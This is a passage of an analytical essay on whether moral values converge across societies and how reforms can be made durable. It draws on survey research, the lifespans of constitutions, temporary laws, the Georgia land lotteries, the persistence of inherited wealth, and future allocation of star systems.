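A change of +0.64 means the odds multiply by about 1.9 in ten years. Across all 33 questions, the correlation between argument advantage and change was 0.63, which accounts for about 40% of the variation. When the researchers split the societies at random into two groups, the patterns of change in the two groups were always similar, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.95. Opinion also moved faster in more liberal societies, although the evidence for that is weaker.

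One exception is support for immigrants' rights, which fell despite a large argument advantage. Strimling and colleagues suggest it fell because the number of migrants rose and people worried about the economic effects. Another is acceptance of beating children, which grew in the 35 countries with data, although arguments about harm count heavily against it. Good arguments therefore don't guarantee progress, even for people whom everyone can see and hear.

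Earlier work on 74 issues helps to explain why opinion changes faster on some issues than on others. According to a Stockholm University summary, opinion on gay rights changed quickly because the arguments in favour are about fairness and the arguments against are about authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia moves slowly because there are strong arguments on both sides. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) supports this explanation with an experiment that gave 375 people arguments on nine issues to see which kinds changed their minds.

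A newer study finds that even norms about trivial matters have tended to change in the same direction across societies. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, asked people in 90 societies how appropriate it is to do things like sing, argue or eat in places such as a library or a bus. For 22 of these societies, they could compare the answers with a survey from twenty years earlier. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22, and listening to music on headphones in 21. Flirting had become less acceptable in 18. The change in attitudes to headphones may have more to do with new devices than with moral argument.

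If the argument model is right, it favours convergence, but it has trouble explaining why slavery was accepted for so long. The arguments against slavery from harm, fairness and liberty are overwhelming, and they were presumably available in ancient Rome. In the model, opinion doesn't change if a society has no moral liberals or if nobody discusses the issue. So perhaps it was a matter of chance that enough people began to argue publicly about slavery and to judge it by these standards. Forty years of surveys can't show how likely that change was, because they were all done after it.

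### Convergence through reflection

People may come to agree about morality by thinking about it more and correcting their mistakes. Many moral disagreements are partly about facts, such as what would happen if euthanasia were legal, and better evidence should reduce these disagreements. If there are moral truths, more careful thinking might lead people towards them from any starting point.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is unlikely that most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it, even in good conditions and with help from superintelligent AI. They doubt that today's agreement is much evidence that moral views will converge, because people with different values all want health, wealth and freedom, which are useful for almost any purpose. A person who cares only about pleasure and one who cares only about satisfying preferences can both support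 a hospital, but they would design very different futures once they could have whatever they wanted.

Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the American government pushed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more. Similarly, two walkers who set off from the same spot are close together after 10 metres, whichever way they went, but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

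Their main argument is a dilemma about the nature of morality. If there are objective moral truths, most people may find them alien, and may avoid learning them or not care once they do. If there are no such truths, nothing leads different people to the same answer. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brains produce them most efficiently. AI advisers wouldn't necessarily help, because people may choose advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians do now.

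MacAskill and Moorhouse, however, ask whether humanity will reach a "mostly-great" future, which MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, defines as one at least half as good as the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. On many views, this requires getting a long list of difficult questions right. Agreeing that slavery is wrong, or that fish can suffer, requires much less. Their argument gives good reasons to doubt that everybody will end up with the same complete moral view, but it is weak evidence about whether a particular reform would have happened anyway.

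They are more hopeful about trade between people with different moral views. Suppose most people want pleasant lives in the Milky Way, and a small group wants to fill distant galaxies with as much happiness as possible. The two groups can divide the universe, and each gets nearly everything it wants. Similarly, if most people are indifferent to farmed fish and a few care very much, the few could pay for better conditions. A value might then shape the future without becoming popular, and a campaigner could achieve a lot by making sure that some people with resources still hold it.

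Trade has its own problems. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless those who do care pay. If a handful of people hold all the power, people with minority values may have nothing to bargain with, and under majority rule the majority may ban what they value most. Trade also does less for groups that want to use the same resources in incompatible ways. MacAskill and Moorhouse still think some agreement combined with trade is the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future.

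### Convergence through shared conditions

Societies might also converge because they come to live in similar ways. According to modernisation theory, industry, education and economic security make people care less about obedience and more about personal freedom. The survey data partly support this, since rich countries tend to share values with other rich countries.

But economic growth has not had the same effect everywhere, as Hong Kong and Canada illustrate. In Europe, richer countries hold values further from the world average, whereas in Asia and Africa there is no clear relationship. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, adds that technology doesn't by itself make values more alike. Writing, for instance, greatly increased the variety of ideas people could express and pass on. A technology can also serve opposing aims, as weapons usually do.

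Convergence of this kind lasts only as long as the conditions that cause it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that liberal values may have spread partly because liberal societies did better economically in the industrial age. If so, these values could lose their advantage in a world where machines do all the work and governments no longer depend on educated, willing workers. A reformer who expects economic change to bring about a reform would need to show that economic conditions will keep supporting it.

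### Convergence through competition

Values can spread without persuasion if the people who hold them have more children, grow richer or win more wars. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a hopeful version, in which altruists who care about future people should save more than people who prefer to spend now, and so should eventually own most of the world's wealth.

This could take centuries. If patient altruists own 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 3% a year while everyone else's grows by 2%, they will need about 470 years to own half. If people make the most important decisions about the future in this century, the altruists will still own less than 3% at that point.

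Competition also rewards whatever helps a group grow, whether or not it is good. A patient person, for example, may be saving for a monument or a holy war. In the fish example, farms that ignore welfare can sell more cheaply, so a country that protects its fish may end up importing them from one that doesn't. Military competition also depends partly on luck, since conquest can make values uniform across a continent, and a few battles may determine which values those are. Schliesser points out that most of MacAskill's own examples of long-lasting values result from conquest. Germany and Japan became democracies after losing the Second World War, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think modern values might be much more authoritarian if Germany had won.

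### Which reforms would not have come anyway

If all societies eventually reach the same values, work on values makes no difference to the far future unless values become fixed before that happens. But convergence may depend on conditions such as peace and open debate. Someone who expects reflection to lead everyone to the truth therefore still has a reason to protect those conditions, though little reason to campaign for any particular conclusion.

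If values depend entirely on chance, a small group could change the course of history, for better or worse, but a later group could also reverse the change, as Napoleon did when he restored slavery in the French colonies. The most valuable opportunities are reforms that might easily never happen but are hard to undo once they do. Abolition may have been one, since countries that abolished slavery have rarely made it legal again. If values instead tend strongly to converge, good reforms are durable but also likely to happen without help.

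The evidence fits partial convergence best. Opinion on many issues moves in the same direction in most countries, but at different speeds and with clear exceptions. A reformer therefore has to weigh the chance of winning against the chance that the reform would have come anyway. Suppose one reform has a 90% chance of arriving before the world settles even if nobody campaigns for it now, and another has a 30% chance. A successful campaign would add 10 percentage points to the first reform's chance and 70 to the second's. If the first campaign has a 50% chance of success and the second only 10%, the first adds 5 points on average and the second adds 7, so the harder campaign is still slightly better.

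Reforms for those who can't speak up for themselves are good candidates for the second kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that many past victims of discrimination won their rights partly by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do this, and people may design digital minds that never complain. The growth of factory farming during a century of progress on human rights suggests that concern for animals doesn't simply follow from concern for people.

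It also matters why a value would not have spread without a campaign. If people who had heard all the arguments would still reject it, that is some evidence that the campaigner is mistaken and that making the value last would be harmful. If they would accept it but nobody would otherwise have raised the question, the campaigner is supplying something people need in order to reflect. Concern for fish may be an example of the second case, since few people have considered the interests of fish, but nobody can be sure until people have debated it.

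## How long founding constitutions last and what they preserve

A reformer who has won a change can try to keep it by writing it into the constitution. In 2002 the German parliament added animal protection to the country's constitution, the Basic Law. Lawyers call this entrenchment, which means making a rule harder to change than ordinary ones. Founders have attempted it in hundreds of constitutions since 1789, leaving a long record of one generation trying to bind the next.

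### How people entrench a rule

Constitutions usually protect their provisions by setting a high threshold for amendment. Amending the United States Constitution normally requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Thirteen states can therefore block a change, and the thirteen smallest have less than 5% of the population. Schacter, in *A Moment for Pragmatism*, counts 27 amendments from over 11,500 attempts.

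In Norway, one parliament receives a proposed constitutional amendment, and a later one, elected after the proposal, must pass it by a two-thirds majority. This delay protects well against brief swings of opinion. Suppose each new parliament has a 10% chance of wanting to repeal a constitutional provision, whatever the last one wanted. If a single parliament can repeal it, the provision has a 7% chance of lasting through 25 parliaments, or about a century. If two in a row must agree, the chance is 80%. But if the public turns against the provision for good, requiring two parliaments delays repeal by only one parliament.

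Some founders make certain clauses unamendable. Under Article 79 of Germany's Basic Law, no parliamentary majority may amend away human dignity, democracy or the federal system. Animal protection isn't on that list, so a two-thirds vote in both chambers could remove it. Drafters can also use unamendable clauses for less noble ends. According to Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, the drafters of Fiji's 2013 constitution made its immunity provisions unamendable.

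Courts can entrench a rule by striking down laws that conflict with it, though judges can also change what the rule means. A rule may also gain defenders because people come to depend on it. Congress could repeal Social Security, the American public pension, by an ordinary vote, but that is very unlikely because tens of millions of pensioners depend on it.

### Constitutional moments

High thresholds for amendment haven't stopped Americans from changing their fundamental law by other routes. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman calls the periods when they did so constitutional moments, in which a political movement wins deliberate and sustained public support for new basic principles, whether or not anyone follows the official amendment procedure. The founding was one of these moments. The Articles of Confederation, the previous constitution, required the consent of all thirteen states for any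 change, but the Framers declared that nine would be enough (Ackerman 2007, *The Living Constitution*).

In the same lectures, quoted in emptywheel's *This Is Not a Constitutional Moment* (2026), Ackerman divides the process into five phases: signalling, proposing, triggering, ratifying and consolidating. In the civil rights era, the signal was the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools. The ruling achieved little by itself, and ten years later only 2% of black children in the former Confederate states attended white schools. In Balkinization's *A Third Founding* (2014), Ackerman describes what followed: a landslide for Lyndon Johnson in 1964, the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and an election in 1968 that gave voters a chance to reverse course. By the autumn of 1970, Richard Nixon had broken Southern resistance to desegregation.

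Critics doubt that voters knew they were changing the constitution. John McGinnis, in Law & Liberty's *Civil Rights and Constitutional Moments*, argues that a formal amendment at least makes it clear to voters that they are doing so. Ackerman replies that hardly anyone noticed the formal amendment of 1964 that banned poll taxes in federal elections, while 70 million people watched Johnson propose the Voting Rights Act. Another critic, on Balkinization (2014), notes that Ackerman had earlier required a constitutional moment to finish within about a decade, and the civil rights era took longer.

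Ackerman thinks judges must uphold such changes until the public revises them. Jack Balkin, another legal scholar, thinks a court with enough new appointees may legitimately dismantle them. Courts can reverse their own rulings. Ackerman wrote in 2006 that Republicans hoped to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that established a right to abortion, by appointing sympathetic judges. The Supreme Court overturned it in 2022, without any change to the text of the Constitution.

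### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to record every constitution of every independent state since 1789. They count a constitution as ended when a country formally suspends it, or replaces it without following its amendment procedure. Of 792 constitutional systems, 192 were still in force in 2006. The average lifespan was 17 years. Half had ended by age 18, and only 19% reached 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), gives 19 years instead of 18 as the age by which half had ended.

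These shares imply that a constitution's risk of ending is about 3.8% a year up to age 18 and about 3% a year from 18 to 50. The book's estimates, quoted in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), show the risk peaking at 2.7% at age 15 and falling to 2% by age 50. The levels can't both be right, since even a risk of 2.7% every year would leave 59% of constitutions in force at age 19. The 2007 paper finds two peaks, near ages 10 and 35. The exact timing is therefore doubtful, but the risk falls somewhat with age in both the shares and the book's estimates.

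The yearly risk that a constitution will end doesn't fall nearly fast enough for constitutions to last indefinitely. If the risk stayed at 2% a year, a constitution that had reached 50 would have a 36% chance of reaching 100 and about one chance in 200 million of reaching 1,000. There are too few very old constitutions to show whether the risk keeps falling. Ginsburg and Melton count only 14 that have reached 100, out of more than 900, although many of the rest are too young to have done so.

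More recent figures cover only some regions. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones calculated the average lifespans of constitutions up to 2025, using current age for those still in force.

| Region | Elkins and colleagues, to 2006 | Jones, to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 32 years | 43 years (with the United States and Canada) |
| Latin America | 12 years | 15 years (with the Caribbean) |
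| Asia | 19 years | Not covered |
| Africa | 10 years | Not covered |
| Oceania | Not given | 52 years |

Jones finds that many countries in these regions now replace their constitutions less often. France's 13 constitutions before 1945 lasted about 12 years on average, and its two since then have averaged almost 40. Elkins and colleagues found the opposite trend worldwide, with constitutions adopted after 1945 being the most fragile. Much of the difference may be because Jones leaves out Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe. A new worldwide estimate could use the data up to 2025 that the Comparative Constitutions Project announced in *Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!*

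### Why flexible constitutions last longer

Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are easier to amend. They used each constitution's amendment procedures to estimate how easy it was to change, then compared constitutions one standard deviation above and below the average. The easily amended ones had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for the rigid ones. These figures imply that the risk of a constitution ending was about 0.7% a year for the first group and 4% for the second.

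Constitutions also lasted longer where courts could review laws. Approval by referendum or elected convention helped in democracies but not in dictatorships. Long constitutions lasted slightly longer than short ones, which surprised the researchers. Ginsburg and Melton suggest that detail shows the parties trusted each other enough to reach agreement, and that it may include promises to powerful groups, who then have a reason to defend the whole document.

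Flexibility helps a constitution last because a president who wants more power than it allows can amend it. If amendment is difficult, the president may replace the constitution instead. In the 1990s and 2000s, the constitutions of Argentina, Brazil and Colombia survived, but only by being amended to relax the term limits their presidents wanted to escape. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela couldn't get amendments past their legislatures, so they replaced their constitutions.

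The result also depends partly on definition. A constitution counts as the same one however much it changes, as long as the changes follow its amendment procedure, and South Koreans have completely overhauled theirs that way. The advice to write an easy amendment rule has even weaker support. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton find that the rule predicts change less well than a country's "amendment culture", or how often it amended its previous constitution.

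A flexible constitution may preserve surprisingly little of what its founders wrote. Elkins and colleagues compared documents on 92 features. A new constitution correlates with the one it replaces at 0.53, while a constitution after a year of amendments correlates with its earlier self at 0.98. Norwegians have made 316 amendments to their 1814 constitution, spread over 67 different years. If each of those years brought the average amount of change, and the changes accumulated at random, the correlation with the original would be

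$$0.98^{67} \approx 0.26$$

which is lower than after one outright replacement. This is crude, because Norwegians may have revised the same articles repeatedly. But Norway's founders excluded Jews from the kingdom, gave the vote mainly to property owners and civil servants, and left the king to choose the government. Later Norwegians reversed all of that without replacing the document.

This is good evidence that a framework can last for two centuries while people remain free to change course, but it is much less encouraging for someone who wants a particular clause to last. The same easy amendment rule that helps the constitution survive also makes it easier for opponents of the fish law to remove it.

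### Text, institutions and values

The US Constitution has been in force since 1789, an apparent success for entrenchment, but its protections for slavery did not last. The framers were willing to entrench things that their descendants would find appalling, and they barred any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of slaves before 1808. In 1861 Congress approved an amendment to prevent any future amendment from abolishing slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it. The Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery four years later, after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Congress then used military governments in the South to push the Fourteenth Amendment through state legislatures.

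A clause's effect can change completely even when its wording does not. The Fourteenth Amendment has guaranteed "equal protection of the laws" since 1868. The Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that racial segregation was compatible with those words, then ruled in 1954 that it was not. In the 1930s, the Court struck down much of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, then accepted a far larger role for the federal government after he won re-election in a landslide. Slate notes that many current laws on the environment, workers and discrimination go beyond what the founding generation thought the federal government could do.

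American political institutions have changed much less than American ideas of citizenship and liberty. Americans held elections on schedule even during the Civil War, and each state still has two senators. MacAskill's claim that the Founders' liberal values survive in recognisable form is true of free speech and regular elections. But later generations decided who counted as a citizen and what liberty required, and founders who owned slaves would have disliked those decisions.

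France's constitution of 1791, by contrast, lasted little more than a year, and fourteen others followed it, as *The Endurance of National Constitutions* recounts. It was extremely rigid. The first two legislatures could not propose any change, and after that three consecutive legislatures had to agree on a change before a revision could begin. Yet its statement of values, the Declaration of the Rights of Man, is part of France's constitution today because later people admired those values enough to bring them back.

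Constitutions and political systems often change independently in other countries too. Chileans returned to democracy under the constitution that Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship had written, though they amended it heavily. The Dominican Republic had 29 constitutions between 1844 and 2006, under governments that Elkins and colleagues describe as authoritarian throughout. Mexico has limited its presidents to one term since the 1930s, but a single party held the presidency until 2000, so for most of that time the limit didn't produce the democracy that might seem to be its purpose.

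Germany's unamendable clause is an attempt to protect the values themselves. In 1933, Hitler's government got two-thirds of parliament to pass a law that let it ignore the Weimar constitution, and the Basic Law's drafters wanted to make such a step illegal. The clause has stood since 1949, but no German parliament since then has tried to abolish democracy, so nobody knows how much the clause has helped preserve it. American democracy has lasted longer, though *America's Amoral Constitution* argues that no rule in the US Constitution is beyond amendment.

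An unamendable clause does not stop people from discarding the whole constitution. Tunisia's 2014 constitution had several such clauses, and the country replaced it in 2022. Bolivia's 1828 constitution barred any amendment until 1838, but the country had a new one by 1831. These clauses all depended on people to enforce them, which is why Forethought regards a constitution enforced by AI as something new.

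### Whether constitutions shape values or record them

Founders tend to write down what they and their allies already believe. If a value then lasts for centuries, the text may have preserved it, or people might have kept it anyway. Norway's history suggests that the text can matter very little. Its 1814 constitution listed only 14 of the 116 rights that Ginsburg and Melton track, and the list stayed short by modern standards for two centuries, yet Norway scores at the top of every index of human rights protection.

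A borrowed constitution can last a long time yet have little effect on how a country is governed. Settlers from the United States modelled Liberia's 1847 constitution on the American one, and it lasted 133 years. For most of that time, the settlers' descendants, a small minority, ran the country through a single party.

Still, a constitution's text could plausibly have an effect of its own. Citizens who resent a ruler's abuses may stay quiet because they don't know whether others will join them. A written limit on power gives them all the same signal when a ruler oversteps it. This makes resistance easier to organise, and a ruler who expects resistance may not overstep the limit. When Germany invaded Norway in 1940, King Haakon refused to appoint the Nazis' preferred leader, Vidkun Quisling, and told his cabinet he would abdicate if they advised the appointment. Ginsburg and Melton think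 the constitution might not have survived if he had given in.

On this account, a clause works best when most people already support it. This limits what a reformer can achieve by entrenching an unpopular value, and an old clause with strong support may have lasted mostly because of that support. The text matters most when support dips for a few years, or when supporters are numerous but badly organised. German law on animals fits this fairly well. Two-thirds of parliament had to agree to add animal protection to the Basic Law, and intensive farming is still legal in Germany.

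### Jefferson, Madison and laws that expire

In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law should expire after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) quotes the letter in support of temporary commitments. Jefferson got the number from mortality tables, which showed that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in slightly under 19 years. He also anticipated the objection that a new generation can repeal any law it dislikes. He argued that repeal takes a majority and much effort, and that organised interests can block it, so a law's survival doesn't prove that people want it.

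Madison answered in February 1790 that a government which kept expiring would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each deadline would risk leaving the country with no government. Property would lose value as the laws protecting it neared their end. He also argued that some debts pay for things that benefit later generations, who can fairly help repay them, and that if silence never counted as consent, no law could bind anybody who came of age after it passed.

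The average lifespan that Ginsburg and Melton report for constitutions is also 19 years, by coincidence. This does little to vindicate Jefferson, because many of those constitutions ended in coups and wars. Brazil's constitution of 1934 barred its president, Getúlio Vargas, from re-election in 1938, so he annulled it in 1937. Such replacements are closer to the disorder Madison feared than to a generation calmly reconsidering its laws.

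Jefferson's rule would also make it very hard for a reform to last. A law would have to be renewed 52 times to survive for a thousand years. If it had a 90% chance of renewal each time, its chance of surviving that long would be about 0.4%. To have an even chance, it would need a 98.7% chance at every renewal. So the law would last only if people supported it very steadily or renewed it without thinking.

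Forethought proposes a milder version, in which major new laws and institutions would lapse after, say, 20 years unless legislators reauthorised them. The deadline could also be a set amount of computation, in case AI speeds up the pace of change. Forethought recommends this especially where people don't yet know enough to decide well, as with the rights of AI systems.

The governments that founded Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, signed only interim agreements in 1964. Negotiations over permanent terms began in 1969, and the new agreements came into force in 1973. The promise of a second negotiation helped persuade other countries to join a project that the United States dominated. Comsat, an American company, began with about 61% of the votes, and the permanent terms capped any member's share at 40%. The interim years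 still shaped what followed, because by the second negotiation the satellites were in orbit and the members had a working organisation to keep.

### Whether temporary laws lapse

Some temporary laws do end. Congress gave the first Bank of the United States a 20-year charter in 1791 and let it lapse in 1811, when the vice-president broke a tie in the Senate by voting against renewal. The second bank lost its federal charter in 1836 after Andrew Jackson vetoed its renewal. The federal ban on assault weapons, a ten-year law passed in 1994, expired in 2004. All three had determined opponents, who needed only to block renewal.

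Renewal can become routine when nobody powerful objects. Britain's income tax is formally temporary, and Parliament has renewed it every year for well over a century. Parliament has also had to renew the law of military discipline since 1689, at first usually every year and now with a new act every five years. That arrangement is older than the US Constitution, and the law would lapse if Parliament did nothing. It is hard to say whether these renewals are repeated endorsement or habit, since few voters know they happen.

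The Voting Rights Act shows what can go wrong when legislators renew a law without revising it. Part of the act required certain states and counties to get federal approval before changing their voting rules, and Congress originally limited this to five years. It renewed the requirement in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006, the last time for 25 years. The deadlines made Congress vote again, but in 2006 it kept a formula that chose which places to cover using data from 1972 and earlier. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down that formula as out of date, and the requirement stopped working.

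These cases are too few and too famous to show how often temporary laws lapse, but they suggest that the outcome depends heavily on who has to act. Fourteen American states reverse Jefferson's default. At fixed intervals, usually every 20 years, they ask voters whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution, which stays in force if voters decline. New Yorkers declined in 1977, 1997 and 2017. In 2017 public-sector unions campaigned hard against a convention, partly because the existing constitution protects their members' pensions.

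## Early allocations of land, wealth and space resources

Property rights sometimes outlast the constitution that protects them. French revolutionaries confiscated the Catholic Church's land in 1789 and sold it, and most of the buyers kept it through a republic, an empire and a restored monarchy. So influencing who gets a resource first might have a more lasting effect than drafting a constitutional clause. But if the resource keeps changing hands, it may soon stop mattering who had it first.

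In 1960, the economist Ronald Coase gave the classic reason for thinking this. His argument, now called the Coase theorem, is that if people can bargain and trade at no cost, a resource ends up in its most valuable use whoever owned it first. Suppose a lake is worth $100,000 to a fish farmer, and an animal charity would pay up to $60,000 to keep it empty. The lake becomes a fish farm whoever owns it at the start. If the farmer owns it, the charity can't afford to buy it. If the charity owns it, the farmer offers $80,000, and the charity sells because it can help more fish by spending the money elsewhere.

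The two cases still differ by $80,000. The theorem concerns how people use a resource, not who ends up rich. For the far future, the money may matter more than the lake, since the charity can spend it on changing people's minds. The first owner may also affect how the lake is used. A charity that could raise at most $60,000 to buy the lake might refuse any price the farmer could pay if it already owned it, because what people will pay depends on what they have.

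Bargaining also has costs, which Coase himself thought could delay or prevent an efficient outcome. The US state of Georgia ran something close to an experiment on how long such delays last.

### Land that kept its first shape

In the early nineteenth century, Georgia gave most of its territory to white settlers in eight lotteries. Officials put slips with names in one barrel and slips with land parcels in another, added blanks to make the numbers equal, and drew one slip from each. They wanted a method that was hard to rig because land companies had bribed a majority of the state legislature in the 1790s. Before the draw, surveyors divided each area into equal parcels, which ranged from 40 to 490 acres depending on the area.

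In *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem*, Bleakley and Ferrie (2012) used these differences to test how long an arbitrary starting size lasts. They compared farms on either side of the boundaries between areas, and lottery land with nearby land that settlers had claimed or bought piecemeal. For 50 to 80 years, farm size tracked the original parcel size almost one for one. The effect then shrank gradually and was gone after 150 years.

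The effect was strong at first. On one page of tax records from 1830, ten years after the lottery for Lowndes County, 16 of the 20 farms listed were still 490 acres, or a simple multiple or fraction of 490. Owners could sell a parcel the day they won it, and many did, but changing the size of a farm was harder because a farmer who needed more land had to find a neighbour willing to sell some. Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that badly sized farms lowered land values by about 20% in 1880. The Coase theorem was eventually about right on farm size, but only after a century and a half.

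Georgia had land to give away because the Creek and Cherokee peoples had been expelled from it. Trade in the land never reversed that earlier and much larger transfer.

The first allocation of land in the American West still has effects today. The Homestead Act of 1862 gave settlers free land, often 160 acres, if they lived on it and farmed it for five years. In *Property Right Acquisition and Path Dependence*, Allen and Leonard (2021) compared homesteads with land that the government sold for cash between 1862 and 1940. Satellite data show that homesteading has a negative effect on land use today, although both kinds of owner had the same legal rights. Allen and Leonard attribute this to homesteaders having settled early, so that they were already "in the way" when better uses came along. An earlier version of the study, Leonard and Allen's *Property Rights and Path Dependence*, also reports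 a lasting effect on parcel sizes and incomes.

Allen and Leonard find that land quality can't explain the gap, although homesteaders may have got worse land. Homesteading surged only after about 1900, as they describe in another article, and earlier settlers may have taken the best land by then. Mattheis and Raz (2021) also find that areas with more homesteading are poorer and more rural today.

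Homesteading looks much better in Smith's *Land Concentration and Long-Run Development in the Frontier United States* (2026), because the paper compares homesteaded land with land that the government had granted to railroads in a checkerboard pattern. The railroads could sell any amount of land to one buyer, and rich buyers took thousands of acres. Land that began in concentrated ownership is worth 4.5% less today and has 23% less fixed capital, such as buildings and irrigation. Maryland Today's *UMD Economist Finds Land Policy Stretching Back to the American Frontier* explains that large owners often rented to tenants, who had little reason to improve the land because somebody else would get much of the benefit.

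These results are compatible, since homesteads could do worse than land sold for cash and better than land sold by railroads. But they show how hard it would have been in 1862 to predict even the direction of the Homestead Act's effect on the modern economy. Smith finds that the modern effects are 23% to 64% of their historical size. If they faded steadily over 100 to 150 years, their half-life is about 50 to 230 years.

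Trade corrects a bad initial allocation faster when the law permits it. In Palm Springs, California, the federal government assigned alternating blocks of land to the Agua Caliente tribe and to a non-Indian owner. Limits on selling, mortgaging and leasing the tribe's blocks kept builders away. According to Turtle Talk's *Randall Akee on Checkerboarding and Coase*, the tribe's land caught up in homes and property values after the government relaxed those limits in 1959. An owner who leases land can let someone else build on it and still collect the rent, so the use of a resource can converge completely even if its ownership doesn't change.

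### Fortunes won and lost

Georgia also provides evidence on whether the first owners' families stay ahead. In the lottery of 1832, about one draw in five won a 160-acre parcel of former Cherokee land. In *Shocking Behavior*, Bleakley and Ferrie (2010) followed for almost fifty years the families of 14,306 men who were eligible to take part.

By 1850 the winners were about $748 richer than the losers on average, which was about five years' pay for an unskilled labourer. But their sons were no richer or more literate as adults than the losers' sons, and their grandchildren were no more likely to go to school. If the winners' children had divided the gain, each son would have had about $140 more in 1870. Bleakley and Ferrie can reject a difference that large under reasonable assumptions about interest.

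The Civil War took much of slaveholders' wealth. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) compares white Southerners who were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. Because people are hard to match across censuses, it relies mainly on how common their surnames were among slaveholders. By 1870, slaveholders had about 38% less wealth than people who had been equally rich in 1860 but owned no slaves.

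By 1900 the slaveholders' sons had caught up, and by 1940 the grandsons were slightly more likely to have gone to high school than those of the comparison group. In the published version, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021) write more cautiously that the sons "almost entirely recovered" and the grandsons "completely converged". The sons often married into slaveholding families that had lost less, which may have brought them capital and jobs. Most of the families had also kept their land, because plans to redistribute it had collapsed by 1866.

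The recovery was only relative to other rich Southerners. The whole region fell far behind the North, and Ager and colleagues find that about a quarter of that larger loss was still visible among sons in 1900. The 1900 census didn't record wealth, so the study estimates it from each man's occupation and place of residence. This method counts two farmers in the same county as equally rich, even if one has ten times as much land.

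Emancipation's effect on the relative wealth of slaveholding families mostly disappeared within a generation, but the people they had enslaved remained legally free.

Some family advantages seem to last far longer than either of these shocks. In 1427 officials in Florence surveyed every household's property. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, matched the surnames in that survey with Florentine tax records from 2011. They estimate that people whose ancestors were at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 now earn about 5% more than people whose ancestors were at the 10th. For wealth in real estate, the same comparison gives a difference of 12%.

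These differences are small, but ordinary estimates of inheritance would predict none at all. Barone and Mocetti's figure for earnings is an elasticity of about 0.04, which means that 10% higher earnings among ancestors go with 0.4% higher earnings today. For wealth, studies of fathers and sons typically find an elasticity of 0.27 to 0.37. Compounded over twenty generations, even 0.37 would leave about two billionths of the original advantage. To end up with 0.04, each generation would have to keep

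$$0.04^{1/20} \approx 85\%$$

of the advantage of the one before. Barone and Mocetti suggest that families rose and fell much less in the fifteenth century than they do now, and that grandparents and more distant ancestors may have an influence of their own.

A shared surname doesn't prove descent, though, and families that left Florence or died out are missing from the data. Wealth in 1427 also wasn't assigned at random, and rich families may have passed on connections and a place in certain professions as well as money. Barone and Mocetti find, for example, that descendants of lawyers are more likely to be lawyers. The Georgia lottery separates the effect of money from these other advantages, and money alone did very little for the next generation. A reformer who transfers wealth once, without changing people's connections, should probably not expect a lasting change in which families are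 rich.

### Why some allocations last longer than others

A lottery winner could lose a fortune without anyone else's cooperation, by spending it, investing it badly or dividing it among their children. A grid of farms is harder to change because each farm can grow only if another shrinks. Rules about who may own land can last even longer, since a government enforces them and existing owners would lose if they changed.

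The territory of states is an extreme case of an early allocation that lasts, because states rarely sell it. Russia's territory grew fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better weapons. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that modern Russia is still powerful despite its political upheavals, largely because of the land it inherited. Its temporary lead in technology became a lasting advantage because it came while there was land to take.

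They think this could happen again on a much larger scale in space. The Sun gives off roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company that built the first large industry in space could outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer. About 10 billion galaxies are also within reach. They calculate that sending a one-kilogram probe to each of them at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute, although building the equipment to capture and use that energy is a much bigger task.

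On Earth, conquest has eventually redrawn most borders. Star systems may be different if they are defence-dominant, meaning much easier to hold than to capture. Forethought's essay on path dependence argues that, in that case, whoever first received a star system could keep it indefinitely.

Trading star systems after they are first allocated would change who owns them without erasing the initial differences in wealth. Someone who sells a star system gets something of similar value in return, so they stay about as rich as before. Latecomers with nothing to sell would get nothing through trade. People without property can sell their labour today, but labour may be worth very little once machines can do all the work.

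### First possession, auctions and plans

The simplest way to allocate star systems is to let whoever arrives first keep them. This favours whoever has the most advanced industry when settlement begins. A head start of a few years could decide who gets the nearest stars, but for other galaxies speed matters more. Suppose one group sends a probe towards the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, at 99% of the speed of light, and a rival launches one a century later at 99.9%. The rival's probe passes the first after about 11,000 years and arrives more than 20,000 years ahead of it. The early leader still wins if it uses its lead to build the faster probes too, or to stop its rivals from launching.

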